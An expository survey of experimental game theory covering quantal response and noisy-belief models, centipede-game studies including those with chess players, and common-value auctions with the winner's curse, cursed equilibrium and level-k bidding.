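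Haile and his co-authors did not reject the theory either, but recommended holding the errors fixed across related games and testing whether choices change as predicted. Goeree and Holt's two games with unequal prizes allow such a test. With payoffs in cents, Column players' choices imply a λ of about 0.045 when Row's prize is 320 and 0.041 when it is 44. Row players' choices imply 0.28 and 0.51, which means they responded to their own prize 6 to 12 times as sharply as Column players responded to theirs. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) also reports that a common λ fits Column players reasonably well but misses the large shift by Row players.

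Row players' choices are easier to understand if they did not expect Column players to react to the unequal prizes. When the prize is 320 cents, Top pays 180 cents on average and Bottom pays 60 against someone who picks Left half the time. A level-1 player in the level-k model believes that Column plays this way. Quantal response equilibrium rules out this explanation because it assumes that people forecast each other correctly.

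The theory has a similar problem with the size of payoffs. In the logit version, doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ, so higher stakes should bring play closer to Nash equilibrium. In 2000, Richard McKelvey, Thomas Palfrey and Roberto Weber found no such effect in asymmetric matching pennies. Friedman shows that other regular versions can explain the usual departures from Nash equilibrium only if their predictions change noticeably when all payoffs are multiplied by a constant or when a constant is added to them.

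### Noise in beliefs

In Friedman's alternative, noisy belief equilibrium, the noise is in players' beliefs rather than their choices. Each player draws a belief at random from a distribution centred on what the opponent actually does, and best responds to it without error.

In Ochs's game, Top is the best response for any Row player who thinks the chance of Left is above 20 per cent. If the true chance is 40 per cent and beliefs scatter around it, most Row players will choose Top. A bigger prize lowers the threshold, so more people choose Top. In matching-pennies games this model allows exactly the same choice shares as regular quantal response equilibrium. But its predictions don't change with the stakes, because multiplying all payoffs by ten leaves every threshold the same.

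The two models allow the same choices in these games, so an experimenter can tell them apart only by asking people what they believe. Friedman and Ward (2024), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, did so with 110 students at Columbia University and Barnard College. In every game Row's prize for Bottom and Right was 20 points, and the prize for Top and Left was 80, 40, 10, 5, 2 or 1. Each point gave a 1 per cent chance of winning $10. The students first played 20 rounds without stating beliefs. In 40 further rounds they stated the chance that a random opponent from the first stage had chosen a particular option, and then made their own choice. In this second stage they played each of the six games five times, and they learned no results until the end.

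Each student's beliefs about the same game varied a lot. The highest and lowest of a student's five answers were 25 percentage points apart on average for Row players and 21 for Column players. The students had no new information to learn from, and their answers showed no overall trend. The answers predicted choices, so the variation was not all careless reporting. When a Column player's stated belief rose by one point, the chance of choosing the option it favoured rose by 0.4 to 1 point.

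To compare noise in beliefs with noise in choices, Friedman and Ward predicted each student's choices twice. One prediction replaced the five beliefs with their median and kept the random errors in choosing. The other kept all five beliefs and assumed perfect best responses. On average, the predictions missed the actual choice shares by 11 points each for Row players, and by 13 and 16 points respectively for Column players. Assuming random play would have missed by 36 points for Row players and 41 for Column players. So the two kinds of noise mattered about equally, and a model that includes only one will overstate its effect.

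Column players made the best response to their own stated beliefs 85 per cent of the time, but Row players did so only 64 per cent of the time, mostly because of the games with very small prizes for Top. If the prize is 1 point and Row thinks Column will play Left nine times in ten, Top is worth 0.9 points on average and Bottom 2. But Bottom has a 90 per cent chance of paying nothing, compared with 10 per cent for Top. In an earlier version of the study, from 2019, Friedman and Ward found that over some range of beliefs in each game, Row players more often chose the worse option because the better one was likelier to pay nothing. Ordinary risk aversion can't explain this, because the points were chances of winning a fixed $10, so the better option was the one with the higher chance of winning it.

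Players' beliefs were also wrong on average, which neither model allows. Column players expected Row players to favour the bigger prize overwhelmingly, but Row players split their choices fairly evenly. The own-payoff effect was much weaker than in Goeree and Holt's games. Row players' forecasts were only slightly too close to 50 per cent. Friedman and Ward suggest that players whose own prizes are unequal think harder about how the opponent will react. They had assigned the roles at random, and Row players also showed more strategic sophistication in a separate set of games.

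*S Equilibrium* (2023) makes a related criticism of quantal response equilibrium. In one of its games, option B was the best reply to people's average stated beliefs, but no regular version of the theory could predict that most people would choose B, because the theory requires beliefs to match actual choices.

### Stating beliefs before choosing

Perhaps people fail to best respond because they never think through the game. Alempaki and colleagues tried to make them do so. They had 100 students at the University of Nottingham play eight games in which each player had three options and payoffs ranged from £0 to £10. In each game, students first ranked the possible pairs of payoffs to themselves and the other player from best to worst. They then estimated how many of the ten people in the other role would choose each option. Finally, they chose their own option with both sets of answers still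 on the screen.

The students chose the best response to their own stated beliefs 54 per cent of the time. Choosing at random would have given about 33 per cent. Assuming they were risk-averse did not raise the 54 per cent figure.

Some students might have cared about what the other person earned, which could be checked using the rankings. Counting a choice as best if it had the best expected rank, instead of the highest expected payoff, raised the rate to 57 per cent. For the 44 students who disliked unequal payoffs, it rose from 54 to 61 per cent. Preferences about other people's earnings therefore account for only a small part of the failures, at least as far as a ranking of payoffs can capture them. It would miss, for example, a student's wish to punish an opponent for an unkind move.

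Students made poor choices less often when the loss from them was larger, as quantal response equilibrium predicts. They were also less likely to choose the best option when it contained the lowest payoff in the game, much as Friedman and Ward's Row players avoided the option that usually paid nothing. They expected opponents to choose the level-1 option 52 per cent of the time, but chose their own level-1 option 50 per cent of the time, even though the best reply to a level-1 opponent is the level-2 option. Many of them seem to have formed a forecast and then ignored it, which wrong beliefs about opponents cannot explain.

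Another 94 students played the same games without the preliminary questions, and their choices did not differ significantly. Other experimenters have found that asking for beliefs does change play. Rachel Croson reported in 2000 that people who first guessed how much others would put into a common fund contributed less than people who made no guess, which brought them closer to equilibrium.

Friedman and Ward found that after stating their beliefs, Row players were less likely to go for the bigger prize, while Column players' choices barely changed. A control group of 54 students who played both stages without stating beliefs showed no change, so asking for beliefs must have caused the shift. Friedman and Ward's best guess is that it drew Row players' attention to what Column would do. If so, the beliefs Row players stated may not be the ones that guided their earlier choices, and some players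 may have had no clear belief about Column until asked.

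## The centipede game

In the beauty contest and matching pennies, players choose at the same time. When they move in turn, each can see what the other has done and must think ahead to what the other will do next. Robert Rosenthal introduced the best-known game of this kind in 1981 to show that thinking ahead can lead to strange-looking results. Ken Binmore later named it the centipede, after a version with 100 moves.

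Two players, Red and Blue, start with two pots of money, one four times the size of the other. Red moves first. The player whose turn it is can take the larger pot, which ends the game and leaves the smaller pot to the other player, or pass, which doubles both pots and hands over the turn. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey used a version with four moves:

| How the game ends | Red gets | Blue gets |
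|---|---|---|
| Red takes at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Blue takes at move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| Red takes at move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Blue takes at move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 |

### Working back from the last move

Backward induction solves a game by finding the best choice at the final decision, then using that answer to solve the decision before it. At move 4, Blue gets $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing, so he takes. Red foresees this at move 3 and takes, since she gets $1.60 by taking and only $0.80 by passing. At move 2, Blue expects her to take and prefers $0.80 now to $0.40 later, so he takes. At move 1, Red therefore chooses between $0.40 and $0.20, and takes. The game ends at once, although both players would have earned four times as much if each had passed once and Red had then taken.

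The argument needs each player to be nearly certain of what the other will do. A player who passes gets half as much if the other takes next. If the other passes too, the player can get four times as much. Let x be what the player could take now and p the chance that the other passes. Passing is better when

(1 − p) × x/2 + p × 4x > x,

which simplifies to p > 1/7. The threshold is the same at each of the first three moves. A perfectly selfish and rational Red should pass if she thinks that more than one Blue in seven will pass after her. Only at move 4 do beliefs about the other player stop mattering.

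### What players did

For *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992), McKelvey and Palfrey had students from Caltech and Pasadena City College play against each other through computers. The experiment involved 138 students in seven sessions, according to *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in Caltech's magazine, Engineering & Science. Each student kept the same role throughout and never met the same opponent twice, so nobody could use what they had learned about a particular opponent.

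EconPort's *The Centipede Game* reports that Red took at the first move in 7 per cent of the four-move games, 1 per cent of the six-move games and 15 per cent of the games with higher payoffs. Only one student took at every opportunity. One player left with $75, whereas a Red player who took immediately in every game would have earned $7, including the show-up fee.

Games ended earlier as the students gained experience. Westveld and Hoff (2010), in *A Statistical View of Learning in the Centipede Game*, reanalysed the 281 four-move games, most of which had ended at the second or third move. Games ended about 0.067 of a move sooner with each game played, or roughly 0.6 of a move sooner by the tenth game, which brought the students only part of the way to the equilibrium. To check whether chance could produce this trend, they shuffled the order of the games 1,000 times, keeping who had played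 whom and how each game had ended. No shuffle gave a trend as steep as the real one. A replication, *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015), found somewhat faster unravelling towards the equilibrium.

### Three reasons to pass

Students may pass because they cannot reason backward, because they doubt that their opponents will, or because some of them want the other player to do well. McKelvey and Palfrey initially favoured the last explanation. In their model, a small share of players are altruists who pass out of generosity, and everyone knows such people exist. This gives selfish players a reason to pass too. If Blue thinks Red might be an altruist, he may pass in the hope that she will pass again and leave him the larger pot at move 4. The model predicts that players become more likely to take as the pots grow, and the students did.

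A second set of experiments undermined this account. In *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*, Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey started with two equal pots, and each pass moved a quarter of the smaller pot into the larger one. The total never grew, so a generous player could not create more money to share by passing, and taking at once gave the fairest split. More than half of the games still went past the first move, but all of them ended early.

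McKelvey and Palfrey then turned to quantal response equilibrium, in which players make mistakes and expect others to make them too. Its logit version is also solved backward from the last move. With a precision λ of 2 and payoffs in dollars, Blue gains $1.60 by taking at move 4, so he takes with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2 × 1.60)), or 96 per cent. The remaining 4 per cent chance that he passes makes passing at move 3 slightly more attractive to Red, who takes there 76 per cent of the time. Because these chances of a later pass also make passing more attractive at earlier moves, Blue takes at move 2 only 38 per cent of the time, and Red takes at move 1 only 24 per cent of the time.

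Small errors at the end therefore produce a lot of passing at the start, even without altruistic players. But the basic formula can't explain all the passing. For any value of λ, it predicts that Red takes at move 1 at least about 23 per cent of the time, whereas Red actually did so 7 per cent of the time. Westveld and Hoff improved the fit by letting λ differ between the two roles and rise with practice. They also found that games that shared a player tended to end at similar points, so some of the variation that the model treats as noise reflects lasting differences between people.

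### Chess players

Chess players practise predicting an opponent's moves several turns ahead, so they should be good at backward induction. In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) had highly ranked players play a six-move centipede game against each other. Taking on the first move earned $4, and the pots could grow to $256 and $64. The first player took immediately in 69 per cent of games, and every Grandmaster (the highest rank in chess) did so. In their laboratory experiment, only 3 per cent of games between students ended that way (Futility Closet, *The Centipede Game*, 2013), but play moved towards the equilibrium when students faced chess players. Palacios-Huerta and Volij concluded that play depends on a player's own rationality and his view of the opponent's, rather than on altruism.

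In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) copied the chess players' game as closely as they could at two American tournaments and found the opposite. Only 3.9 per cent of their 102 pairs ended the game at the first move, and none of the 16 Grandmasters who moved first did so. First players who passed went on to earn about $45 on average, so taking $4 at the start would have been a poor response to how their opponents played. But 37 per cent of those who reached the last move also passed, which was certain to cost them $64. One Grandmaster said he would have stopped against an enemy, but he regarded his opponent as a friend.

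The same people played a game that tests backward induction without any role for kindness or trust. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total. Whoever reaches 100 wins $10, and the other player gets nothing. A player who brings the total to 90 can always win, because the opponent can't reach 100 in one turn and must leave a gap of 9 or less. The same reasoning makes 80 a winning total, then 70, and so on down to 10, so the second player can always win. In a variant with numbers from 1 to 10, the winning totals are 89, 78, 67 and so on down to 1, so the first player can always win.

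In 57 per cent of pairs, one player reached 10 in the first variant and made no mistakes afterward. Only 13 per cent of pairs solved the second variant at the first opportunity, which suggests that round numbers had helped players in the first. Fifteen people played both variants perfectly. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and none of them took the money on their first move. The fifteen passed on about 84 per cent of their centipede turns, almost the same rate as people who showed no skill at the number games. The group is small, but the comparison makes it hard to attribute passing to an inability to reason backward.

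The two studies still disagree about what masters do. The extra games do not seem to be responsible, because only 1.9 per cent of the pairs who played the centipede first ended it immediately. Levitt and colleagues point out that tournament players often cooperate, for example by agreeing to draws or to split prize money. That could explain why their subjects passed, but Palacios-Huerta and Volij's players came from the same profession. Perhaps one group expected ruthless opponents and the other friendly ones, but the players' choices alone cannot show whether this is so.

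Palacios-Huerta and Volij varied the opponent in the laboratory, which shows that expectations matter but doesn't show which ones. A chess player may pass against a student because he thinks the student can't reason backward, or because he thinks students are nicer. Rampal's *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices* (2020) removed the second possibility. Two players took turns removing one, two or three items from a box of nine, and whoever removed the last one lost. The second player can always win, but winning paid 500 points to a first player and only 200 to a second player. The loser got 50. Each player asked for a role, and a random draw decided whose request counted. Going first is worth the risk if the chance that the opponent will make a mistake is more than one third.

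Rampal gave 74 people 12 rounds of practice, then mixed them with 80 newcomers and told everyone whether each opponent had practised. The practised players usually asked to go second against each other, but were significantly more likely to ask to go first against newcomers. In a second experiment, practised players did the same against people who had just lost a similar game to a computer. Generosity can't explain this, because only one player can win. At least some experts depart from the backward-induction solution because they expect others to get it wrong.

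### Planning ahead or moving in turn

If people reason about their opponents' mistakes, how an experimenter collects their choices might matter. Players can move in turn or choose a complete plan in advance, such as "pass once, then take". Standard game theory treats these as the same game. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, tested a theory that treats them as different games.

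In the cognitive hierarchy model, players think that everyone else is at a lower level than themselves. The dynamic cognitive hierarchy extends this model to games with several moves. Level-0 players choose at random at every decision. Players at higher levels start with a belief about the others' levels, update it after each move they see, and best respond to it.

Suppose that in the four-move game a level-2 Red thinks that 40 per cent of Blues are at level 0 and 60 per cent at level 1. A level-0 Blue tosses a coin at each turn. A level-1 Blue believes that Red is tossing coins, so he passes at move 2 and takes at move 4. Every level-1 Blue passes at move 2, but only half of the level-0 Blues do, so if Blue passes, Red lowers her estimate that he is at level 0 from 40 to 25 per cent. Half of the level-0 Blues would pass again at move 4, so she puts the chance of another pass at 12.5 per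 cent. This is less than the one-in-seven chance she needs to gain by passing, so she takes at move 3.

Now suppose that both players choose plans in advance. Blue has three: take at move 2, take at move 4, or never take. A level-0 Blue picks each with probability one third, so he passes at move 2 two thirds of the time instead of half. Among the Blues who pass there, 31 per cent are now at level 0, and half of these never take. The chance of another pass is therefore 15.4 per cent, more than one in seven, so Red plans to pass at every turn. The theory predicts that games end later when people choose among plans than when they move in turn. If they must mark "take" or "pass" separately for each of their turns, including turns they may never reach, a random player again chooses each with probability one half, and play should be the same as when people move in turn.

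Hu and colleagues had 192 people at Caltech and the University of California, Irvine play six different six-move games using all three methods. Games ended at move 4.00 on average when people chose among plans, compared with 3.86 both when they moved in turn and when they marked each turn separately. A game in which nobody took counted as ending at move 7. People always moved in turn last, because that method reveals how the opponent played, so practice may have affected that comparison. The order of the other two methods varied between sessions, and the difference between them was also significant.

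The effect was small, about a seventh of a move. Hu and colleagues had used pilot data to pick three games in which the theory predicted a strong effect and three in which it predicted almost none, but the effect was no larger in the first three. Adding quantal responses to the hierarchy fitted the choices better and explained which games showed the larger effects. However, they made this second forecast after seeing the results, although they estimated the model using only the pilot data.

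### What a surprising move reveals

Backward induction also assumes that an unexpected move doesn't change what players believe about each other. If Red passes at move 1, Blue sees a move that no rational player would make under the theory. Game theorists call such a move off-path because it departs from the expected course of play. Philip Reny argued in 1992 that the pass destroys any shared belief that both players are rational, so the rest of the backward induction argument need not hold. Textbooks usually treat an off-path move as a rare slip that gives no information about the next choice.

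In the centipede game, a player may pass by mistake, out of generosity or to lure the opponent into passing. *Off-Path Beliefs* (Gonçalves, Kneeland and Ziegler, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by using decisions in which the only sensible motive is to get more money. 225 people in Britain chose between two sums for themselves, such as £0.95 and £1.05. They then chose between two boxes, each containing two sums, and picked a sum from the box they had chosen. Picking the box without the largest sum is an off-path move. Another 225 people predicted these choices and could win a bonus for accuracy.

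The predictors greatly overestimated how often people make mistakes, even in a task where nobody had to reason about anyone else. They expected people to choose the smaller of two sums 14.2 per cent of the time and the wrong box 17 per cent of the time, but the actual rates were 2.4 and 5.7 per cent. In a centipede game, overestimating the other player's mistakes in this way would make passing look more attractive.

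Among people who had picked the wrong box, the rate of choosing the smaller sum rose by about 10 percentage points, to nearly 13 per cent, because careless people were more likely to have picked that box. The predictors raised their forecasts by only 4 points, to about 18.5 per cent. Their forecasts were still too high, but they had learned too little from the choice of box. Gonçalves and colleagues estimate that they used about a ninth of the information it contained.

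About 13 per cent of the predictors always assigned zero probability to someone picking the wrong box. When the experimenters asked them to suppose that a person had done so, they expected no more mistakes from that person than from anyone else. Someone who reasoned this way in the centipede game would see the other player pass, still expect them to take at the next opportunity, and so take first.

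## Common-value auctions and the winner's curse

In a common-value auction, the prize is worth the same to every bidder, but nobody knows how much. The usual example is oil companies bidding for the right to drill in a stretch of seabed. Any of them would find the same oil, but each has its own survey and estimate. A rival's low bid is therefore evidence that the oil is worth less than a company thought. Bidders who ignore this evidence tend to pay too much, which economists call the winner's curse. Some use the term only when winners lose money on average, and others use it whenever people bid more than they would in equilibrium.

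### Why the winner has usually guessed too high

When seven companies estimate the value of the same oil field and their estimates are right on average, the highest estimate is almost certainly too high. If companies with higher estimates bid more, the company with the highest estimate wins. A company's estimates can therefore be right on average across all the auctions it enters and still be too high in the ones it wins.

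In the best-known laboratory design, a computer draws a value at random and gives each of n bidders a private signal. The signal is equally likely to fall anywhere between ε below the value and ε above it. On average, the n signals divide this range into n + 1 equal gaps, so the highest signal lies one gap, or 2ε/(n + 1), below the top of the range. It therefore exceeds the true value by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, conclude that a bidder whose signal x is the highest should expect the prize to be worth

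x − ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

If ε is $10 and the highest signal is $100, the prize is worth $94 on average with four bidders and $92.50 with seven. In a first-price auction the winner pays his own bid, so someone who bid these amounts would only break even. The equilibrium bid is about $90 in both cases, which leaves an average profit of $4 with four bidders and $2.50 with seven.

Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, ran the first experiment on the winner's curse, with 419 business students. The students bid on jars of coins or paper clips without knowing that each jar was worth $8. They underestimated the value, guessing $5.13 on average, yet the average winning bid was $10.01, a loss of $2.01. The students should have bid less when they had more rivals, but the number of rivals, which ranged from 3 to 25, made no significant difference to the average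 bid.

This shows that the curse is easy to produce, but not that it lasts. Kagel (2003), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, points out that a few extremely inflated bids had a large effect on the average, and that the students did not learn the results of one auction before bidding in the next.

### The wallet game

In the wallet game, two people each look into their own wallet and then bid for the combined contents of both. Christopher Avery and John Kagel tested a version in 1997 in which each wallet held an amount between 1 and 4, with every amount equally likely. They used a second-price auction, in which the higher bidder wins but pays the other's bid.

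A naive bidder with x in his wallet adds 2.5, the average amount in the other wallet, and bids x + 2.5. The equilibrium bid is 2x. If the other bidder has y and bids 2y, a bidder with x who wins pays 2y for a prize worth x + y, so he gains x − y. This gain is positive only when x is larger than y, which is exactly when a bid of 2x wins. Neither bidder would want to change their bid after seeing both wallets.

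If both bid naively, the person with more money still wins, but pays y + 2.5 and so earns x − 2.5. The winner loses money when his own wallet holds less than 2.5, which happens in one auction in four. With 2 in one wallet and 1.5 in the other, the winner pays 4 for a prize worth 3.5. The winner earns 0.5 on average, compared with 1 under equilibrium bidding. Naive bids can also be below the equilibrium bid. Someone with 4 in his wallet bids 6.5 instead of 8.

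Avery and Kagel's less experienced bidders followed the naive rule closely. Cohen and Li report that the line 1.13x + 2.64 best fits these bidders' bids. Bidders who had already played 25 auctions moved only part of the way towards equilibrium, and their best-fitting line was 1.34x + 1.99. Eyster and Rabin note that some of the less experienced bidders offered more than x + 4, the most the prize could be worth. A failure to learn from winning cannot explain those bids.

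In another treatment, one bidder received an extra 1 for winning. In equilibrium, this small advantage is enough for the favoured bidder to win every auction. The favoured bidder bids more, so winning implies a lower value for the other bidder, who therefore bids less. If both bid naively, the favoured bidder would win about 78 per cent of the time. In the experiment, the favoured bidder won between 62 and 71 per cent of the time.

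Georgalos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025), in *An experimental study of a continuous Japanese-English auction for the wallet game*, had 48 people at Lancaster University play this game in pairs. Each wallet held 30 or 80 tokens with equal probability, and the prize was worth the sum of the two wallets. The price rose one token at a time until one player dropped out, and the other then bought the prize at that price. An equilibrium player drops out at twice the amount in their own wallet. A naive player adds 55, the average amount in the other wallet, to the amount in their own, and so drops out at 85 or 135.

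| Wallets | Value of prize | Equilibrium price | Price if both are naive | Average price paid | Winners who lost money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 30 | 60 | 60 | 85 | 82.35 | 84% |
| 30 and 80 | 110 | 60 | 85 | 94.33 | 18% |
| 80 and 80 | 160 | 160 | 135 | 135.20 | 6% |

Average prices were much closer to the naive prediction than to the equilibrium prediction, and losses became no rarer over 20 rounds. But the naive rule did not describe how most individuals bid. The median player's choices were consistent with equilibrium in 10 of the 20 auctions and with naive bidding in 9.5. This comparison is weak because a winner counted as consistent with a rule whenever the price stopped below that rule's limit, and a low price satisfies both rules. Losers' choices are more informative because losers chose the price at which they left. When losing, the median player left within 10 tokens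 of the equilibrium price only 21 per cent of the time, and within 10 tokens of the naive price 12 per cent of the time.

### Larger groups and more practice

Kagel and Levin's laboratory bidders had more chance to learn than Bazerman and Samuelson's students. After each auction they saw every bid, the signal each bidder had received and the true value of the prize. They started with some cash, and anyone who lost it all had to stop bidding.

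Kagel describes 11 sessions with beginners in which winners lost $2.57 on average over the first nine auctions, whereas equilibrium bidding would have earned them $1.90. The winner made a profit in only 17 per cent of the auctions, and about 40 per cent of the bidders went bankrupt.

Kagel and Levin's 1986 experiment used people who had taken part in at least one earlier series of auctions. In groups of three or four, winners made $4.32 on average, compared with $7.48 with equilibrium bidding. When the same people bid in groups of six or seven, winners lost $0.54 on average, although equilibrium bidding would have earned them $4.82. Bidders became more aggressive against more rivals, when they should have become slightly more cautious. Kagel concludes that practice had taught them how to bid in a particular setting, rather than a principle they could apply to a new one.

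In some auctions, Kagel and Levin announced the lowest signal to everyone. In equilibrium this should raise the seller's revenue. Each bidder has lowered his bid on the assumption that his own signal is the highest. Most bidders are wrong about this, and on average they learn from the announcement that the prize is worth more than they had allowed for, so they bid more. The top bidder then has to bid more too. With inexperienced bidders, however, the announcement did not raise revenue. A possible explanation, from Eyster and Rabin's theory, is that public information corrects the overestimates that had made bidders pay too much, so a seller who faces such bidders earns more by keeping it secret.

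### Managers, dealers and oil companies

In 1989 Douglas Dyer, Kagel and Levin found that construction managers who bid for contracts as part of their job fell prey to the winner's curse in the laboratory and did no better than students. In construction, the firm that most underestimates the cost of a project is likely to win it. The researchers concluded that the curse should be worst in new markets and in markets where people come and go too quickly to learn.

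Dyer and Kagel (1996) examined how the managers' firms had nevertheless survived, and Harrison and List (2007) quote their two explanations in *Naturally Occurring Markets and Exogenous Laboratory Experiments*. The managers had rules of thumb that worked in their own trade but not in the laboratory. The construction industry had also developed ways for firms to escape the curse, and the laboratory auctions left these out.

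Harrison and List ran auctions at a sports-card show in Arizona with dealers and ordinary visitors. Dealers usually know more about a card than the people they trade with. When they bid in that familiar role, they avoided the curse, both with real cards and with an abstract prize whose value the experimenters set. When the experimenters gave them less information than their rivals, they often overpaid. Experience therefore helped dealers in their usual role, with either kind of prize, but did not give them a general understanding of the problem.

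Some of the improvement that experimenters attribute to experience may come from selection. In one series of experiments by Kagel and Levin, "super-experienced" bidders, who had taken part in at least two earlier experiments, did much better than beginners. But the experimenters had not invited back anyone who went bankrupt early on, and Harrison and List add that people who made tiny profits were also unlikely to volunteer again.

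The evidence from oil leases is older and harder to interpret. The idea of a winner's curse goes back to 1971, when three petroleum engineers, Edward Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, argued that oil companies had earned surprisingly low returns on offshore leases because they overlooked the fact that winning suggests the bidder has overestimated a lease's value. Many economists doubted that large firms would keep making the same expensive mistake. They also noted that the claim could be self-serving, since a company that persuades its rivals to fear the curse will face lower bids in future.

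Kenneth Hendricks, Robert Porter and Bryan Boudreau found in 1987 that early offshore leases with seven or more bidders lost money on average. The winner's curse would produce this pattern, but they preferred another explanation. Most tracts drew fewer than six bids. Firms may have allowed correctly for the number of rivals they expected, but bid too much on the few tracts that turned out to be popular.

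Eyster and Rabin think that economists have been too quick to read such studies as evidence against the curse. A study that tests only whether bidders ignored the curse or avoided it completely will miss anything in between. They wanted a model that could measure how far bidders fall short of fully avoiding it.

### Cursed equilibrium

In their model, cursed equilibrium, each player correctly predicts how often the others will take each action. But he believes that with probability χ their actions are unrelated to their private information, and with probability 1 − χ they depend on it as they really do. He chooses the best response to this belief. If χ is 0, the model is the same as Bayesian Nash equilibrium. If χ is 1, the player is "fully cursed" and infers nothing about the others' private information from their actions.

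In a second-price common-value auction, a χ-cursed bidder offers

"Cursed Equilibrium" (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) models bidders who underestimate how much their rivals' bids depend on their rivals' signals. In a second-price common-value auction, such a bidder bids (1 − χ) × (the expected value if the strongest rival has the same signal) + χ × (the expected value given his own signal alone). The parameter χ ranges from 0, where he fully accounts for the link between rivals' bids and signals, to 1, where he ignores it.

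In the wallet game, a bidder with x in his wallet expects the prize to be worth 2x if he assumes the other wallet holds the same amount, and x + 2.5 if he assumes it holds the average amount. Putting weight χ on the second value and 1 − χ on the first gives a bid of (2 − χ)x + 2.5χ. A bidder with 2 in his wallet therefore offers 4 if χ is 0, 4.25 if χ is one half and 4.5 if χ is 1.

The model also explains why winners lose money on average only in larger groups. Fully cursed bidders bid their own estimates, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. With two bidders, that is the lower estimate, which tends to be too low. With three, it is the middle estimate, which is right on average if estimates are spread symmetrically around the true value. With four or more, it tends to be too high. Eyster and Rabin prove that, under the same symmetry condition, average losses require at least four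 bidders for every value of χ. In a review of the experiments, Kagel and Levin found average losses only in groups of five or more.

A model with an extra parameter can always fit at least as well as the model it extends if the analyst picks the parameter's best value afterwards. Eyster and Rabin's result is stronger, because any χ between 0 and 0.6 fitted better than equilibrium in every experiment they analysed, apart from one condition in one experiment. The experiments included auctions, offers for companies and jury votes.

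Cursed equilibrium can explain errors only where other people's information matters. In a private-value auction, each bidder knows what the prize is worth to him, so he has nothing to learn from his rivals and the model predicts Nash equilibrium bids. People often bid more than that in these auctions too, so either overbidding has a second cause or the winner's curse is one result of a more general error.

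### Do bidders think their rivals bid at random?

Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Level-k Auctions*, argue that the winner's curse reflects a wider problem with bidders' beliefs about their rivals. In the main version of their level-k model, a level-0 bidder ignores his signal and picks any possible bid at random. A level-1 bidder expects his rivals to do this, so he thinks that beating them reveals nothing about the prize. In a second-price auction, he bids exactly as a fully cursed bidder would. His mistake is his belief about his rivals, because if they did bid at random, he would be right to learn nothing from winning.

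A level-2 bidder expects to face level-1 bidders, whose bids rise with their signals, so he allows for the bad news in winning. But he often overcorrects, and underbids where a level-1 bidder overbids. In the wallet game, if the other person bids y + 2.5, winning earns x − 2.5 whatever y is. A level-2 bidder with more than 2.5 in his wallet should therefore bid enough to be certain of winning, and one with less should bid so little that he is certain to lose. The average bids of Avery and Kagel's less experienced players show little sign of this, though a few players could have bid this way without it showing in the averages.

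The level-k model has the advantage that it can also produce bids above equilibrium in first-price auctions with private values, because level-1 and level-2 bidders misjudge how high they must bid to win. It cannot do so when values are uniformly distributed, as they were in most of the experiments, because these bidders then make their equilibrium bids.

Crawford and Iriberri also consider a second version, in which level 0 bids the value it estimates from its own signal. In the wallet game, this level-0 bidder is the naive bidder, and level 1 makes the extreme bids that level 2 makes in the first version.

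### Why don't bidders notice their losses?

Cursed equilibrium requires players to know how their opponents usually behave, which they would most obviously learn from experience. But players with that much experience should also have noticed that they tend to lose money when they win. Drew Fudenberg made this objection in 2006, arguing that the curse is real but is not an equilibrium, since people usually become less cursed with practice.

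The answer Eyster and Rabin had suggested is that new bidders may be able to study past bids without ever learning what the earlier bidders knew or what the prizes were worth. That could happen with oil leases, but it does not fit most of the experiments, where, as Crawford and Iriberri point out, bidders saw one another's bids and signals after each round.

Fu, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language on Decision-Making*, auctioned jars of coins to native Mandarin speakers in Beijing, in groups of six or twelve. Each bidder saw ten coins drawn from the jar, and each session was held entirely in Mandarin or entirely in English. Earlier research suggests that using a foreign language weakens quick, intuitive judgments. In the first auction, 95 per cent of winners overpaid in Mandarin, compared with 68 per cent in English. On average, people in the English sessions bid very close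 to the equilibrium. The difference in overpayment rests on only about 20 winners in each language, but the bids of all 350 people showed the same pattern.

Over the next nine auctions the advantage disappeared. Winners overpaid 84 per cent of the time in Mandarin and 85 per cent in English, and average bids in both languages matched the naive rule. After each auction, the bidders saw the two highest bids and the value of the jar. Fu and colleagues suggest that cautious bidders saw how high the winning bids were and decided they had to bid more to win, so that their χ, in cursed-equilibrium terms, rose to 1. Whether or not that explanation is right, the experiment shows that seeing other people overpay isn't enough to stop someone doing the same.

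Cohen and Li respond to the objection by dropping the assumption that players know how others behave. Their theory, cursed rationalizability, removes any option that a cursed player would not choose under any belief about what the others will do, then repeats this with the options that are left. Players must be able to reason about each other's motives, but they need no experience of the game. They still fail to connect other people's actions with what those people know.

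Their example of a venture with an insider and an outsider shows the difference this makes. Entry is worth −1/2 to an outsider who infers correctly, but a cursed outsider values it at +1/4 and enters. He can make this mistake without having watched any insiders. The insider does best to join in good conditions and stay out in bad ones, whatever the outsider does, so he can work out that she will join three times in four.

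The level-k model makes a different prediction here. If the insider joins with probability q regardless of the conditions, entry is worth 3q − 2. A level-1 outsider thinks the insider decides by tossing a coin, so he values entry at −1/2 and stays out. A level-2 outsider knows that the insider joins only in good conditions and correctly stays out too, as do all higher levels. An experiment with this game could therefore distinguish between the two theories.

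In the wallet game, Cohen and Li must also assume that players at first regard every bid by the other person as possible. A cursed bidder then values the prize at x + 2.5, whoever he is bidding against. In a second-price auction, no bid does better than bidding one's own value, so x + 2.5 is the only bid that survives. If players infer correctly, the same procedure leaves every bid between x + 1 and x + 4, including both the naive bid and the equilibrium bid. Avery and Kagel's data therefore count against equilibrium, but they do not prove that bidders reasoned badly about what winning meant, because a bidder who reasoned well but had odd beliefs about the other person might also have bid x + 2.5.

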